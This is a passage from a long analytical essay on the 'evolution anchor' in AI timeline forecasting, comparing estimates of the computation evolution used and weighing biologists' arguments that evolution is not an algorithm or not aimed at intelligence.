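Sempere was not convinced by the division into squares. Animals and objects cross from one square to the next, so the computers would have to keep exchanging information, and a world computed in detail only around its animals might not stay consistent. In the same discussion, Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that Cotra's evidence for falling compute requirements comes from machine learning, and that the compute needed to simulate environments may fall more slowly.

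Cotra had considered environments in her report and expected them to keep needing little computation. For a system that learns from text, code, images or video, the environment is stored data, which takes negligible computation to supply. For systems that learned to play video games, she understood that running the player and running the game took roughly similar amounts of computation. The players were still far from perfect, so engineers could train larger ones on the same games. If a system needed other intelligent agents around it, those could be copies of itself. She thought all this likely but was not confident.

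Her answer works well for the best estimate, because she expected engineers to spend the 10^41 FLOP on training a network by whatever method worked. It supports the upper bound less well, because Karnofsky's assurance depends on the idea that rerunning natural selection would reproduce whatever makes human brains special, and natural selection didn't act on stored text.

Misha Yagudin, another forecaster, gave Sempere a scale for judging the error. An environment that adds 10% to the compute is within the model's precision, one that needs as much compute as the neurons is a concern, ten times as much is a mistake, and 10^10 times is a disaster. A graphics card for every worm would fall between the last two. Sempere still recommended that most readers change their minds only slightly, by between 0.1% and 10%, and that anyone who relied heavily on the anchor change more. Kokotajlo agreed that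 an extra six orders of magnitude would matter to such people, and could push their predicted dates back by decades or even centuries.

### Bodies, cells and atoms

A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose makes a more basic objection in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, arguing that neurons have no "privileged position" in evolution. Learning changes a child's brain, so it makes sense to count what the brain does. But evolution changes DNA, and an animal's brain affects the next generation's DNA only by helping the animal survive and reproduce, which its heart and gut do too.

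This is correct as a description of natural selection. Mutations in a digestive enzyme and in a neuron's ion channel face the same test, which is whether the whole animal leaves offspring. Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because an engineer looking for intelligence can skip the digestion and score candidates by running their brains. Meandering Moose's objection therefore works against the claim that 10^41 measures what evolution did, but only weakly against using the figure as a guide for engineers.

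Including the rest of the body need not add much computation. An adult *C. elegans* has 959 body cells, 302 of them neurons. If every cell took as much computation as a neuron, Cotra's total would roughly triple. Another commenter on Sempere's post thought the omitted computation could be larger, because simple organisms solve hard problems with ordinary cells, and a rerun of evolution would have to include things like immune systems.

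Counting every cell on the planet would raise the total much more. Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell (2015), in *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere*, put the number of living cells at about 5 × 10^30, nearly all of them bacteria and other prokaryotes. At 33 FLOP/s each, the rate Cotra's figure implies for a worm's neuron, they would perform about 2 × 10^32 FLOP/s, or 2 × 10^48 FLOP over the 10^16 seconds since neurons appeared.

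Meandering Moose went further and proposed simulating life molecule by molecule, since DNA is a molecule. The estimate has four factors:

10^28 atoms per person × 10^10 people × 10^6 for other life and the environment × 10^16 seconds = 10^60

This assumes one operation per atom per second. The post itself gives 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt took for a typing error and corrected.

The inputs are rough guesses. Landenmark and colleagues estimate that living things weigh about 2 × 10^12 tonnes, so they contain some 2 × 10^41 atoms. The sum allows for about 500 times as many, 10^44, but the oceans alone contain about 10^47. The assumption of one operation per atom per second is a much bigger underestimate. Chemists who simulate molecules usually recalculate each atom's position every femtosecond or so, or 10^15 times per second, and each recalculation must account for the neighbouring atoms.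 At that rate, even 10^44 atoms would need more than 10^75 operations. The figure of 10^60 is not much use as a bound, because it is too low for a molecular simulation and far too high for anything an engineer would want to run.

### Estimates from the Earth's energy supply

Ege Erdil avoided the question of what to simulate by asking how much computation the Earth's energy could have powered. He used Landauer's limit, a result in physics that links information to heat. Erasing a bit means forcing a memory that could hold either 0 or 1 into one known state. This destroys information, and by the second law of thermodynamics the erasure must release at least a certain amount of heat:

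E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, close to the temperature of deep space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^−23 joules per bit. At 300 K, roughly the temperature of the Earth's surface, it is a hundred times higher. Computers that never erase anything could in theory go below this minimum, but ordinary computers erase bits constantly.

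Ahuja and Schmidt set out Erdil's calculation, which starts from the limit at 3 K and then corrects for its unrealistic assumptions.

| Step | Change | Result per year |
|---|---|---|
| Energy the Earth receives from the sun | | 4 × 10^24 joules |
| Divide by Landauer's limit at 3 K | ÷ 3 × 10^−23 | 10^47 bit erasures |
| Correct the temperature to 300 K | ÷ 10^2 | 10^45 |
| Leave out energy that evolution did not use | ÷ 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^42 to 10^43 |
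| Allow for real systems working far above the limit | ÷ 10^4 to 10^5 | 10^37 to 10^39 |
| Allow 100 to 1,000 bit erasures per FLOP | ÷ 10^2 to 10^3 | 10^34 to 10^37 FLOP |

Erdil settled on 10^36 FLOP per year, which over a billion years comes to 10^45. His corrections allow anything from 10^43 to 10^46.

Independent figures support the corrections, even though they look like guesses. The last two together imply that a FLOP uses between 3 × 10^−15 and 3 × 10^−13 joules. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at Cotra's 10^15 FLOP/s it uses 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP, in the middle of that range. Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that photosynthesis captures 10^14 to 10^15 watts, which is between a thousandth and a hundredth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, as Erdil assumed. His 10^45 FLOP is therefore a reasonable figure for the computation that all of life's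 energy could have powered over a billion years at the efficiency of a human brain.

Nervous systems got only a small part of the energy captured by photosynthesis, since plants and microbes use most of it. Running Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s at the brain's efficiency would take 2 × 10^11 watts, or 0.02% to 0.2% of that energy. Her figure is consistent with the energy available, and on these assumptions it could rise by at most about four orders of magnitude.

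Ahuja and Schmidt thought Landauer's limit was too generous and replaced it with the efficiency of a human being. They calculated this from the computation a person's brain performs and either the energy in the person's food or only the energy the brain consumes. They reasoned that the average joule of sunlight supports less computation than the average joule a human uses, so either conversion should give an upper bound. The bounds were 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the whole body and 6 × 10^40 for the brain, both a little below Cotra's total. Their best guesses were much lower, at 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37.

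The method Ahuja and Schmidt describe does not lead to figures this low. The Earth receives 4 × 10^33 joules over a billion years, enough for 2 × 10^47 FLOP at 2 × 10^−14 joules per FLOP. Reaching 6 × 10^40 takes a further reduction of more than six orders of magnitude. Photosynthesis can account for two or three of those. The rest could reflect the small share of life's energy that goes to nervous systems, but estimating that share means counting animals and neurons again. Knowing the energy supply well therefore does little to narrow the range. Ahuja and Schmidt published their review in 2024 as an unpolished draft, and these two bounds are too uncertain to replace Cotra's figure.

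### Counting what living cells do

Lloyd and Reilly of MIT wanted to know how much information life processes; they were not forecasting AI. They defined a "bio-op" as an elementary molecular change with a biological function, such as making or breaking a chemical bond. They divided the power that photosynthesis captures by the energy of a bond, which is roughly 0.01 to 3 electronvolts depending on its type, and got 10^33 to 10^35 bio-ops per second for all life. Over four billion years, the total is 10^50 to 10^52.

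By Lloyd and Reilly's count, the brain does only a small part of the body's information processing. A human body performs 10^20 to 10^22 bio-ops per second, and the brain's synapses perform about 10^19. The brain figure multiplies 10^11 neurons by 10 firings per second, 1,000 synapses per neuron and 10^4 neurotransmitter molecules per synapse. If they instead count each firing of a neuron or synapse as one operation, the brain's rate falls to between 10^15 and 10^18, and if they count only the information in the spikes, it falls to a few times 10^12. The estimate for the brain alone therefore varies by about seven orders of magnitude, depending on what counts as an operation.

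They wrote the paper after failing to reproduce a 2025 estimate by Philip Kurian. Kurian's lower bound counts photons emitted by fibres inside cells and is ten orders of magnitude below the paper's total. His upper bound assumes that living things devote their entire mass-energy to computing and is eight to ten orders of magnitude above that total.

Landenmark and colleagues, who work in astrobiology, used another unit. They estimated that the world's organisms contain 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA, with less than 1% of it in animals. Cells transcribe DNA, or copy it into RNA, at about 30 bases per second. Multiplying the two figures gives a potential speed of about 10^39 "nucleotide operations" per second. This is far above what is physically possible, because it would require a separate copying enzyme at every base, and each enzyme covers several dozen bases. Nobody knows how much of the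 world's DNA cells are transcribing at any moment, and the paper defends only a speed above 10^24. If the higher speed had held for four billion years, the total would be about 10^56 operations.

A geneticist might prefer to count cells, since each new cell is a chance for a mutation. Crockford and colleagues (2023), in *The geologic history of primary productivity*, estimated how much carbon photosynthesis and similar processes have fixed since life began, and used this to estimate that between 10^39 and 10^40 cells have ever lived. Cyanobacteria, which photosynthesise, probably make up the largest share. The upper figure is a tenth of Cotra's, but the closeness is a coincidence because hers is a number of operations. If each cell copied a genome of about three million base pairs, typical for prokaryotes, they would have copied 3 × 10^45 to 3 × 10^46 base pairs in total.

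| Estimate | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Crockford and colleagues | Cells that have ever lived | 10^39 to 10^40 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, human body | FLOP that sunlight could power at the body's efficiency | 2 × 10^40 (upper bound) |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, human brain | FLOP that sunlight could power at the brain's efficiency | 6 × 10^40 (upper bound) |
| Cotra | About one operation per second for each worm synapse | 10^41 |
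| Erdil | FLOP that sunlight could power, from Landauer's limit | 10^45 |
| Lloyd and Reilly | Molecular changes such as making or breaking a bond | 10^50 to 10^52 |
| Landenmark and colleagues, extended over four billion years | DNA bases transcribed | up to 10^56 |
| Meandering Moose | Atoms simulated, at one operation per second each | 10^60 |

The totals differ by some twenty orders of magnitude because each person counted a different event, and biology has no rule for choosing between a spike, a bond and a base. Measurement error can't explain so large a spread. Cotra puts the number of living nematodes at 10^21, with a range of 10^20 to 10^22, and the age of the first neurons is uncertain by about a factor of two. Engineers define a FLOP by what a processor does with two numbers, but a worm or a forest has no FLOP count until someone picks a model of it, and the count is then of the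 model's operations.

Comparisons of efficiency have the same weakness. The Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems, divided the biosphere's rate of computation by the sunlight reaching the Earth and reported that the biosphere computes orders of magnitude more efficiently than supercomputers. That is true if breaking a chemical bond counts as much as multiplying two numbers. If the rate is instead Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s, the biosphere performs about 10^8 FLOP per joule of sunlight, which is less efficient than a modern chip.

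### What evolution used and what engineers would need

Ahuja and Schmidt noticed that critics of the anchor had been answering two questions without separating them. One is how much computation evolution used to produce human intelligence. The other is how much computation people would need to produce it by a process like evolution, with modern AI and simulation software.

The two amounts could differ in either direction. A stone falls without a computer, but simulating its fall takes some computation, and simulating the molecules of a puddle takes vastly more energy than the puddle uses. For this reason, Ahuja and Schmidt warned that even Erdil's total might not be enough to simulate the Earth. Artificial hardware widens the gap. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) estimates that a FLOP on the latest graphics chips takes about 10^−11 joules, some 500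 times the energy per FLOP that Cotra's rate implies for the brain. On such chips, 10^41 FLOP would take 10^30 joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun in 250,000 years. At Landauer's limit, which the same paper puts at roughly 10^−19 joules for a 32-bit operation, the same computation would take about one day's sunlight.

On the other hand, engineers can leave out most of what happened. They don't need to simulate the bonds that Lloyd and Reilly count in a leaf, and they may not need to simulate the leaf at all. Cotra's figure makes sense as an answer to the second question, because it is the computation needed to simulate the world's nematodes for 600 million years at about one operation per synapse per second. Calling it the amount of computation evolution used adds no information, and doesn't show that simulating neurons alone would be enough.

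To provide that assurance, someone would have to find the least detailed world in which intelligence could evolve, then add the compute needed to simulate it. Sempere proposed this as a research project. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on the first half and made little progress. They had to decide how finely to simulate the world, how much of the Earth's surface to include, and which periods to skip because nothing relevant to intelligence happened in them. These choices also affected one another, since a smaller world holds fewer organisms and produces fewer mutations. They gave up partly because the answer would have been a guess about what might be enough, whereas the appeal of the anchor was that evolution had already produced intelligence once.

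## Is evolution a computation at all?

The estimates so far assume that a fast enough computer could rerun evolution if it simulated enough of the world. Some theoretical biologists deny this. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue that no algorithm can do what evolution does, because organisms keep finding new uses for things and nobody can list those uses in advance. If they are right, there is no number of operations to estimate.

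Their argument supports a weaker conclusion. It gives some reason to doubt that evolution would get far in a simulated world with a fixed list of resources, so rerunning evolution may require a richer world that takes more compute to simulate. But a simulation built up from physics would not need such a list.

### The argument from unlistable uses

The computer scientist Andrea Roli, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, and the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman are writing about AI and artificial life in general, not about Cotra's forecast. Their central term is "affordance", which the psychologist James Gibson introduced in 1966 for whatever an organism's surroundings offer it, good or bad, such as a step it can climb. They define an algorithm as any process that could run on a universal Turing machine, the idealised computer on which real ones are modelled.

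The argument has four premises:

1. Evolution advances by exploiting new affordances. Feathers kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly, and the proteins that make up the lens of the eye began as enzymes.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of a thing in advance. A screwdriver drives screws, but it also opens paint tins and, tied to a stick, spears fish. Nobody could have short-circuited a wire with one in 1265, and nobody knows what people will do with one in a thousand years.
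3. One use can't be deduced from another. An engine block makes a good paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts, but knowing the first use doesn't tell anyone the second.
4. An algorithm can only work with the objects, properties and relations that its programmer defined, explicitly or by implication. It can combine them endlessly, like Lego bricks, but it can't cut a brick into a new shape.

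Roli and colleagues conclude that algorithms cannot discover new affordances. Evolution does discover them, so evolution is not an algorithm.

Kauffman and Roli's *The World Is Not a Theorem* (2021) contrasts evolution with physics. The edges of a billiard table determine every position the balls can take, so a physicist can describe all the possibilities before the first shot. In biology, the relevant variables keep changing. Once elephants cool themselves by spraying water from their trunks, how well a trunk sprays affects survival, and nobody could have known beforehand to include it as a variable.

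They also point out that most of what is possible will never happen. There are 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are about 10^260 possible proteins 200 amino acids long. If each of the 10^80 particles in the universe made a new protein every 10^−43 seconds, the shortest physically meaningful time, making every protein once would take about 10^120 times the age of the universe. (The paper gives 10^37, but that doesn't follow from its own inputs.) This example works partly against them, because the short phrase "every chain of 200 amino acids" defines the whole space, although nobody could ever write out its members. Nobody can, however, give such a short definition of what each protein might turn out to be good for.

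### The version from set theory

Kauffman and Roli also claim that mathematics based on sets cannot describe the future evolution of life. They start from the axiom of extensionality, which states that two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Nobody can list all the uses of a screwdriver or of an engine block, so nobody can prove that the two sets of uses are the same, and they infer that the axiom fails.

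They then argue that numbers can't be defined for the uses of objects either. One standard construction defines zero as the set of all sets with no members. The equivalent for uses would be the set of all objects with no uses, and they hold that there are no such objects. Another construction requires each number to have a successor, but uses have no natural order. They conclude that without numbers there are no equations, and so no mathematical model of how the biosphere will evolve.

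The inference about extensionality is a mistake. The axiom defines when two sets are the same, and doesn't require that anyone be able to check. Mathematicians routinely reason about sets that no algorithm can list, such as the set of all computer programs that run forever. And even if nobody can build numbers out of the uses of screwdrivers, we can still use the ordinary numbers to count atoms or worms.

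Kauffman and Roli anticipate a comparison with the real numbers, which also can't be listed. They reply that a real number is at least a string of familiar digits, whereas a future use doesn't have a name yet. That is a fair point, but it matters only if a model has to include names for future uses.

### Theories of evolution as learning

Other theorists have long described evolution mathematically, often as a form of learning. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked in *Evolvability* (2009) which biological mechanisms are simple enough to evolve within realistic population sizes and timespans. Suppose a cell does best if it switches on a gene only when a particular subset out of 100 possible chemical signals is present. There are 2^100 subsets, or about 10^30, so finding the right one by random trial would take far too long.

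Valiant treats evolution as learning from examples. An organism's genes encode a function that determines its response to each set of conditions, and an ideal function gives the best response. Fitness measures how closely the two functions agree across the conditions the organism meets. In each generation, mutation produces slightly different functions, and selection favours those with higher fitness. A class of functions is evolvable if, from any starting point, this process almost certainly gets very close to the ideal in a number of generations that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With 100 signals, cubic growth would mean a million generations, compared with about 10^30 if the number doubled with each added signal.

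This lets mathematicians answer "could that have evolved?" with a proof. But the theorist must supply the ideal function and a fixed way of encoding the alternatives, so the theory assumes the kind of predefined space that Roli and colleagues say evolution lacks. The theory has also rarely been tested against data. Fidalgo and Ye (2025) implemented it as a genetic algorithm in *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* because it was still largely untested.

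*How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), by the computer scientist Richard Watson and the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry, uses learning theory to explain how evolution could benefit from its past, as a learner does, even though natural selection acts only on present differences. The ways organisms develop have themselves evolved, and they influence which variants mutation produces. If selection has long favoured legs of equal length, for example, it may also have favoured patterns of growth that lengthen all the legs together, and later mutations would then produce fewer lopsided animals. The University of Southampton's *Is evolution more intelligent than we thought?* (2016) presents this as evolution learning from previous experience. On this account, the range of available variants changes as evolution proceeds, which Roli and colleagues would accept, but learning theory can still describe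 the change.

In *Towards a Theory of Evolution as Multilevel Learning* (2021), the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin, the evolutionary biologist Eugene Koonin and two co-authors propose a broader theory of evolution, based on seven principles. The first is that every evolving system has a loss function, a measure of error that evolution reduces, as training reduces a neural network's error. They assume this principle and defend it as a useful way to set up problems, so their theory can't be evidence that evolution is a learning algorithm. Another principle allows evolving systems to add new variables, and they describe evolution by natural selection as open-ended. Treating evolution as learning therefore doesn't require a fixed list of variables, though their principle doesn't predict which variables will come next.

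The most general mathematical link between selection and learning is the Price equation, which divides any change in a population's average trait into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, θ) + E(w × Δθ)

Here θ is the trait and w is relative fitness, scaled so that its average is 1. The covariance term measures the extent to which fitter individuals have higher values of the trait. The other term is the fitness-weighted average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents.

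Suppose half the birds in a population have 10-millimetre beaks and a relative fitness of 0.8, and half have 12-millimetre beaks and a relative fitness of 1.2. In the next generation the shares are 40% and 60%, so the average beak length rises from 11 to 11.2 millimetres. The covariance between fitness and beak length is 0.2, which accounts for the whole change. If every chick's beak were also 0.05 millimetres shorter than its parents', the second term would be −0.05 and the net change 0.15.

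Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, rewrites the covariance as the trait's variance multiplied by the slope of fitness against the trait. In the example the variance is 1 and the slope is 0.2 per millimetre. Steven Frank, an evolutionary biologist, extends this to many traits at once:

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

The force f is the slope of fitness or performance, and the metric M sets how far a given slope moves each trait. The bias b covers changes that don't come from selection, and ξ is random noise. In natural selection, M is the table of variances and covariances among traits. Gradient descent, which trains most neural networks, adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces error. It has the same form with a simpler M.

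Frank says the Price equation is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It would apply equally to the change in the average size of stones on a beach when a storm washes the small ones away. It can't show that evolution is an algorithm, because it holds for anything with an average that changes. Its fitness term, w, comes from counting who actually survived and reproduced, so the equation doesn't require a list of uses, but it also can't predict what will be useful next.

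The philosopher Daniel Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Frank's law classifies algorithms without showing which of them faithfully simulate evolution. He derives a test for asexual populations whose genotypes vary continuously. The variance of the random noise added in each generation must equal the variance introduced by mutation, minus any growth in the population's own variance. Grimmer proves that ordinary gradient descent with that noise faithfully simulates Darwinian evolution. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) also classes stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the slope from random samples of the data, as cumulative selection on a network's parameters.

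Koonin and Frank are also evolutionary biologists, so not everyone in the field shares Kauffman's view. But these theories don't refute him. Where they make predictions, the theorist must first supply the fitness function, and Kauffman argues that nobody can write down the fitness function of the future.

### Whether a simulation needs the list

In a physical simulation, nobody has to write that function down. If a program tracks every atom in an engine block and a coconut, it can calculate the forces when the block falls on the coconut and the shell breaks, although no programmer listed "cracks coconuts" among the block's properties. Similarly, if a simulation calculates how air moves, a feather that evolved to keep an animal warm will also push against the air. Simulated animals that benefit from this will leave more offspring, whether or not a programmer anticipated flight.

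Roli and colleagues come close to conceding this. They allow that a program could discover that the block can crack coconuts if it could deduce this from the facts that the block is hard and sharp-cornered and that coconuts break. In an atomic simulation, those facts follow from the physics. The use is then implicit in what the programmer supplied, so by their own standard an algorithm could discover it.

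Kauffman and Roli reply that biology explains a part by what it does for the whole organism. Hearts exist because pumping blood kept organisms alive, and a list of atoms doesn't explain that. Their point about explanation is right, but a simulation could contain hearts without explaining them. The simulation would fail only if living things did something that its physics left out.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, writes that organisms break no laws of physics and that computers can approximate physical processes. He thinks programs can even imitate, at some level, the way a cell maintains itself. But he argues that most physical processes are not computations, even though our simulations of them are. The evolution anchor can be reconciled with this distinction, because its 10^41 FLOP makes sense only as the compute needed to run a simulation.

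Kauffman and Roli consider Laplace's imaginary intellect, which knows the position of everything and can calculate the whole future, and answer that "we are clearly referring to human impossibility". Limits on human foresight don't restrict what a computer can run. Someone rerunning evolution doesn't need to predict the swim bladder, or even to get one, because the run only has to produce intelligence by some route.

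The same gap appears in a recent exchange with the astrobiologist Sara Walker. She argued that nobody needs to go through every function of a screwdriver, since most are irrelevant to the future of life. Garte, Marshall and Kauffman (2025) reply in *The Reasonable Ineffectiveness of Mathematics in the Biological Sciences* that a model in Laplace's sense has to predict every future step. That requirement is a problem for anyone forecasting the Earth's actual future, but not for someone who only wants a comparable history.

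Garte and colleagues make a stronger claim, that biology "transcends the limits of computation". One of their examples is a flatworm whose head degenerates in water containing barium, which the species doesn't encounter in the wild. The worm regrows a head that tolerates barium, and only a few genes change their activity. The response is striking, but nothing in the example rules out an explanation from ordinary chemistry, which a detailed simulation would include. Garte and colleagues also suspect that undiscovered laws of physics underlie cognition, and such laws could make a simulation based on known physics fail. They admit that they can't prove the universe isn't deterministic.

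Jaeger has a more technical argument, from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, that any simulation of an organism must be incomplete. Roli and colleagues compare Rosen's result to Gödel's theorem that no consistent set of axioms captures every truth of arithmetic. Any given model will miss some behaviour, and a model extended to include that behaviour will miss something else. Roli and colleagues accept that algorithms may capture most of what organisms do, and that the truths the axioms miss hardly ever matter in practice. The argument would undermine the anchor only if someone showed that intelligence is among the behaviours that every model misses.

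### What the objection does to the anchor

The objection is more persuasive against simplified simulations, where the programmer decides what counts as a resource. In Avida, an artificial-life system, self-copying programs compete for computing time and can evolve to use new "nutrients", but only those the designers made usable at the start. Roli and colleagues report that all such simulations eventually stop becoming more complex, and take this as support for their argument.

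The stalling might reflect a limit on all algorithms, or only on small programs in simple environments. The experiments were tiny compared with an evolution-sized run, and their worlds contained very little. Avida has also produced complex features through a series of simpler ones, as Grimmer notes. Nobody has run an experiment large enough to tell which explanation is right.

If bare surroundings are the cause, 10^41 is too low as an upper bound, because it leaves out the richer world a rerun would need. That world need not be simulated atom by atom, since a program that calculates how water flows doesn't need a separate entry for swimming. Roli and colleagues don't show how to work out how much detail is necessary, so their objection raises the bound by an unknown amount.

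If organisms do things that no computation can reproduce, the bound is undefined, because no amount of FLOP would guarantee success. Cotra's other anchors would then be in doubt too, since four of the five start from the computing speed of the human brain, which is part of an organism. A forecaster who gave this possibility a 5% chance should add up to 5 percentage points to the last row of Cotra's table, which covers requirements beyond every anchor, and scale the other rows down to match. Shifting the evolution anchor by a few orders of magnitude would not account for this possibility.

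### The claim that algorithms cannot be generally intelligent

Roli and colleagues argue that artificial general intelligence is impossible for any system equivalent to a Turing machine, including a robot. Their definition of general intelligence includes choosing one's own goals and coping with ambiguity. Organisms have goals because they must constantly rebuild themselves to stay alive, while an algorithm's goals come from its designers. Nothing matters to an algorithm, they argue, so it can't tell which features of the world are relevant.

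Their example is a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. By moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it cannot know that this discovery is progress and that pushing the block to the left is not. They argue that if success takes several such steps, the robot can succeed only by blind luck.

This argument would rule out too much, because natural selection has the same limitation. Mutations occur regardless of whether they would be useful, and selection doesn't favor a mutation that helps only in combination with three others until those others are present. Evolution nevertheless produced animals that crack nuts with stones. If organisms overcame this difficulty through agency, Roli and colleagues need to explain how the first agents arose without it.

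Jaeger adds two differences between organisms and computers. A computer's software is separate from its hardware, but a cell's genes encode the enzymes that read and copy them. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and most problems are poorly defined, while an algorithm has a small world in which its code and data define everything. He concludes that AI should be called "algorithmic mimicry", and that truly general AI, if anyone ever builds it, will come out of a biology laboratory.

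Roli and colleagues used mathematics to illustrate what algorithms lack, so it offers a test of their argument. They cited Andrew Wiles's comparison of proving Fermat's Last Theorem to stumbling through dark rooms until he found each light switch, and they argued that such insights are not algorithmic. As of late 2026, AI has settled several famous open problems. An internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős had posed in 1946, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). The long-standing Jacobian conjecture in algebra also now has a counterexample, found with an AI model. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

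Roli and colleagues had already replied to results like these. They wrote that a chess program surprises its opponent only because people can't follow so many steps, and that its moves are still deductions. They answered the point that neural networks find patterns nobody told them about by saying that the designers still chose the data and the measure of success. Jaeger counts long mathematical proofs among the tasks where algorithms beat people. Garte and colleagues call what AI does "synthetic induction", meaning deduction that looks like inference from examples, and add that training on much of the internet makes it less impressive.

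With these replies, the theory survives but no longer predicts how well machines will perform. If a machine can find the counterexample without insight, we can't use machines' lack of insight to predict what they will fail to do. Roli and colleagues acknowledge a serious objection, that observers might be unable to tell true agency from good mimicry, in which case their argument might have no practical importance. They answer that their account of agency explains more about living things, which may be true but doesn't help forecast what AI will do.

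Recent models still show some of the weaknesses they describe. Epoch AI tested several on its own research tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. That fits Jaeger's view that algorithms are bad at judging relevance, though it could equally be a shortcoming that further training reduces. The distinction between mimicry and the real thing matters little for Cotra's forecast, because she defined transformative AI by its effect on the world.

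## What was natural selection selecting for?

Natural selection favours whatever leaves more offspring in a particular place and period, so even if a computer could rerun evolution, the run would not be aimed at intelligence. Greater intelligence spreads only where its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Biologists raise this point against the idea that evolution was heading towards humans. Forecasters use it to defend the anchor, arguing that an engineer who selected for intelligence directly should need far less than 10^41 FLOP. That argument supports the upper bound fairly well but is less useful for a best estimate, because nobody can say how large the reduction would be, and much of it depends on engineers knowing what to select for.

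### Why biologists say evolution has no goal

Organisms look designed, and before Darwin, design was the best explanation available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness*, Darwin's theory allows a purely causal account of this apparent purpose. No step in natural selection depends on what would be useful a million years later.

Whether a trait is an improvement therefore depends on the environment. The Mexican tetra is a river fish with ordinary eyes, but some populations live in dark caves and are blind. The visual system uses about 15% of a small tetra's resting energy and 5% of a larger one's. In a cave, a fish without eyes needs less food and is at no disadvantage.

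The same trade-offs apply to intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even where cleverer animals have an advantage, higher energy needs or a longer childhood may cancel it. They add that learning is less valuable in dangerous surroundings, because an animal that dies young has little time to use what it learned. Weak selection for intelligence also slows later progress, since one improvement has to spread before another can build on it.

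### What a bigger brain costs

The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight and uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the brain's glucose use peaks in early childhood at the equivalent of 66% of resting metabolism, and that the body grows most slowly when the brain uses the most glucose. This suggests that human children grow up slowly partly because their brains use so much energy.

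Delaying breeding is a disadvantage because some animals die while they wait. Suppose a mutation makes an animal cleverer but postpones breeding by a year. If 30% of the young die each year, only 70% of those that would have bred survive to do so, and the survivors must each leave 43% more offspring to make up for the loss. If 5% die each year, about 5% more is enough. A large brain can therefore evolve more easily in a species that already lives long and safely.

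Those figures are only an illustration, but experimenters have measured such trade-offs directly. In a 2013 study, Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. After two generations, the lines differed by about 9% in brain size relative to body size. Large-brained females did better in a test of telling quantities apart, but large-brained fish had smaller guts and produced fewer young.

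Brains have also shrunk where their benefits no longer justified the energy they used. *Myotragus*, a goat-like animal that lived on Majorca and Menorca for some five million years without mammalian predators, had a brain about half the size of those of mainland relatives of the same weight. The extinct dwarf hippos of Madagascar had brains up to 30% smaller than expected for their body size. Such cases rule out a general tendency for brains to grow whenever a lineage has enough time, but they don't show how often brains shrink, and brain size is a crude measure of intelligence.

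Nematodes matter more than goats in Cotra's sum. They have presumably stayed tiny because the benefits of a bigger brain would not have outweighed its drawbacks in a worm's way of life, so most of the 10^41 FLOP comes from animals in which selection was not leading towards high intelligence.

### Whether selection maximises anything

Biologists also disagree about whether natural selection maximises fitness, which someone who compares evolution to a training run might say was its target. Birch's *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* explains that ecology textbooks often assume it does, while most population geneticists doubt that the assumption can be justified.

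The best-known result in favour is the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which the geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. In a version for separate generations, it states:

increase in average fitness = additive genetic variance in fitness ÷ average fitness

The additive variance is the part of the variance in fitness that comes from adding up the average effect of each gene. Suppose a gene has two equally common versions, A and B, and that AA animals have a fitness of 1.2, AB animals 1.0 and BB animals 0.8. Under random mating, a quarter of the animals are AA, half are AB and a quarter are BB, so average fitness is 1 and the variance is 0.02. After one round of selection, A's share rises from 50% to 55% and average fitness rises to 1.02, as the theorem predicts. Because a variance can't be negative, the theorem seems to imply that selection can never reduce average fitness.

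Natural selection can lower a population's average fitness. In a hypothetical wood where every tree is short, each tree leaves ten surviving seedlings. A tall tree among short ones gets more light and leaves twelve, so tallness spreads. Once every tree is tall, none gets extra light but all still use resources to grow tall trunks, so each leaves only eight. A short tree among tall ones would leave six, so selection keeps the trees tall. Selection has favoured the fitter type at every step, yet average fitness has fallen by a fifth. An Evolution textbook note makes the general point that populations do not evolve toward higher average fitness when fitness depends on how common each type is.

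Average fitness can fall even without such competition. In 1964 the Australian statistician Patrick Moran studied a standard model with two genes. According to *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model* (Deakin, 1973), he proved that average fitness does not depend only on how common each version of a gene is, that a population can settle where average fitness is not at a peak, and that average fitness can drop from one generation to the next.

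A simplified case shows why. Each organism carries one copy of each of two genes. The combinations AB and ab have a fitness of 1, while Ab and aB have a fitness of 0.5. If half the population is AB and half is ab, average fitness is 1. With random mating, half of all matings pair AB with ab, and if the genes shuffle freely, half the offspring of those matings are Ab or aB. A quarter of the next generation therefore has a fitness of 0.5, and average fitness falls to 0.875, even though A, a, B and b are each as common as before.

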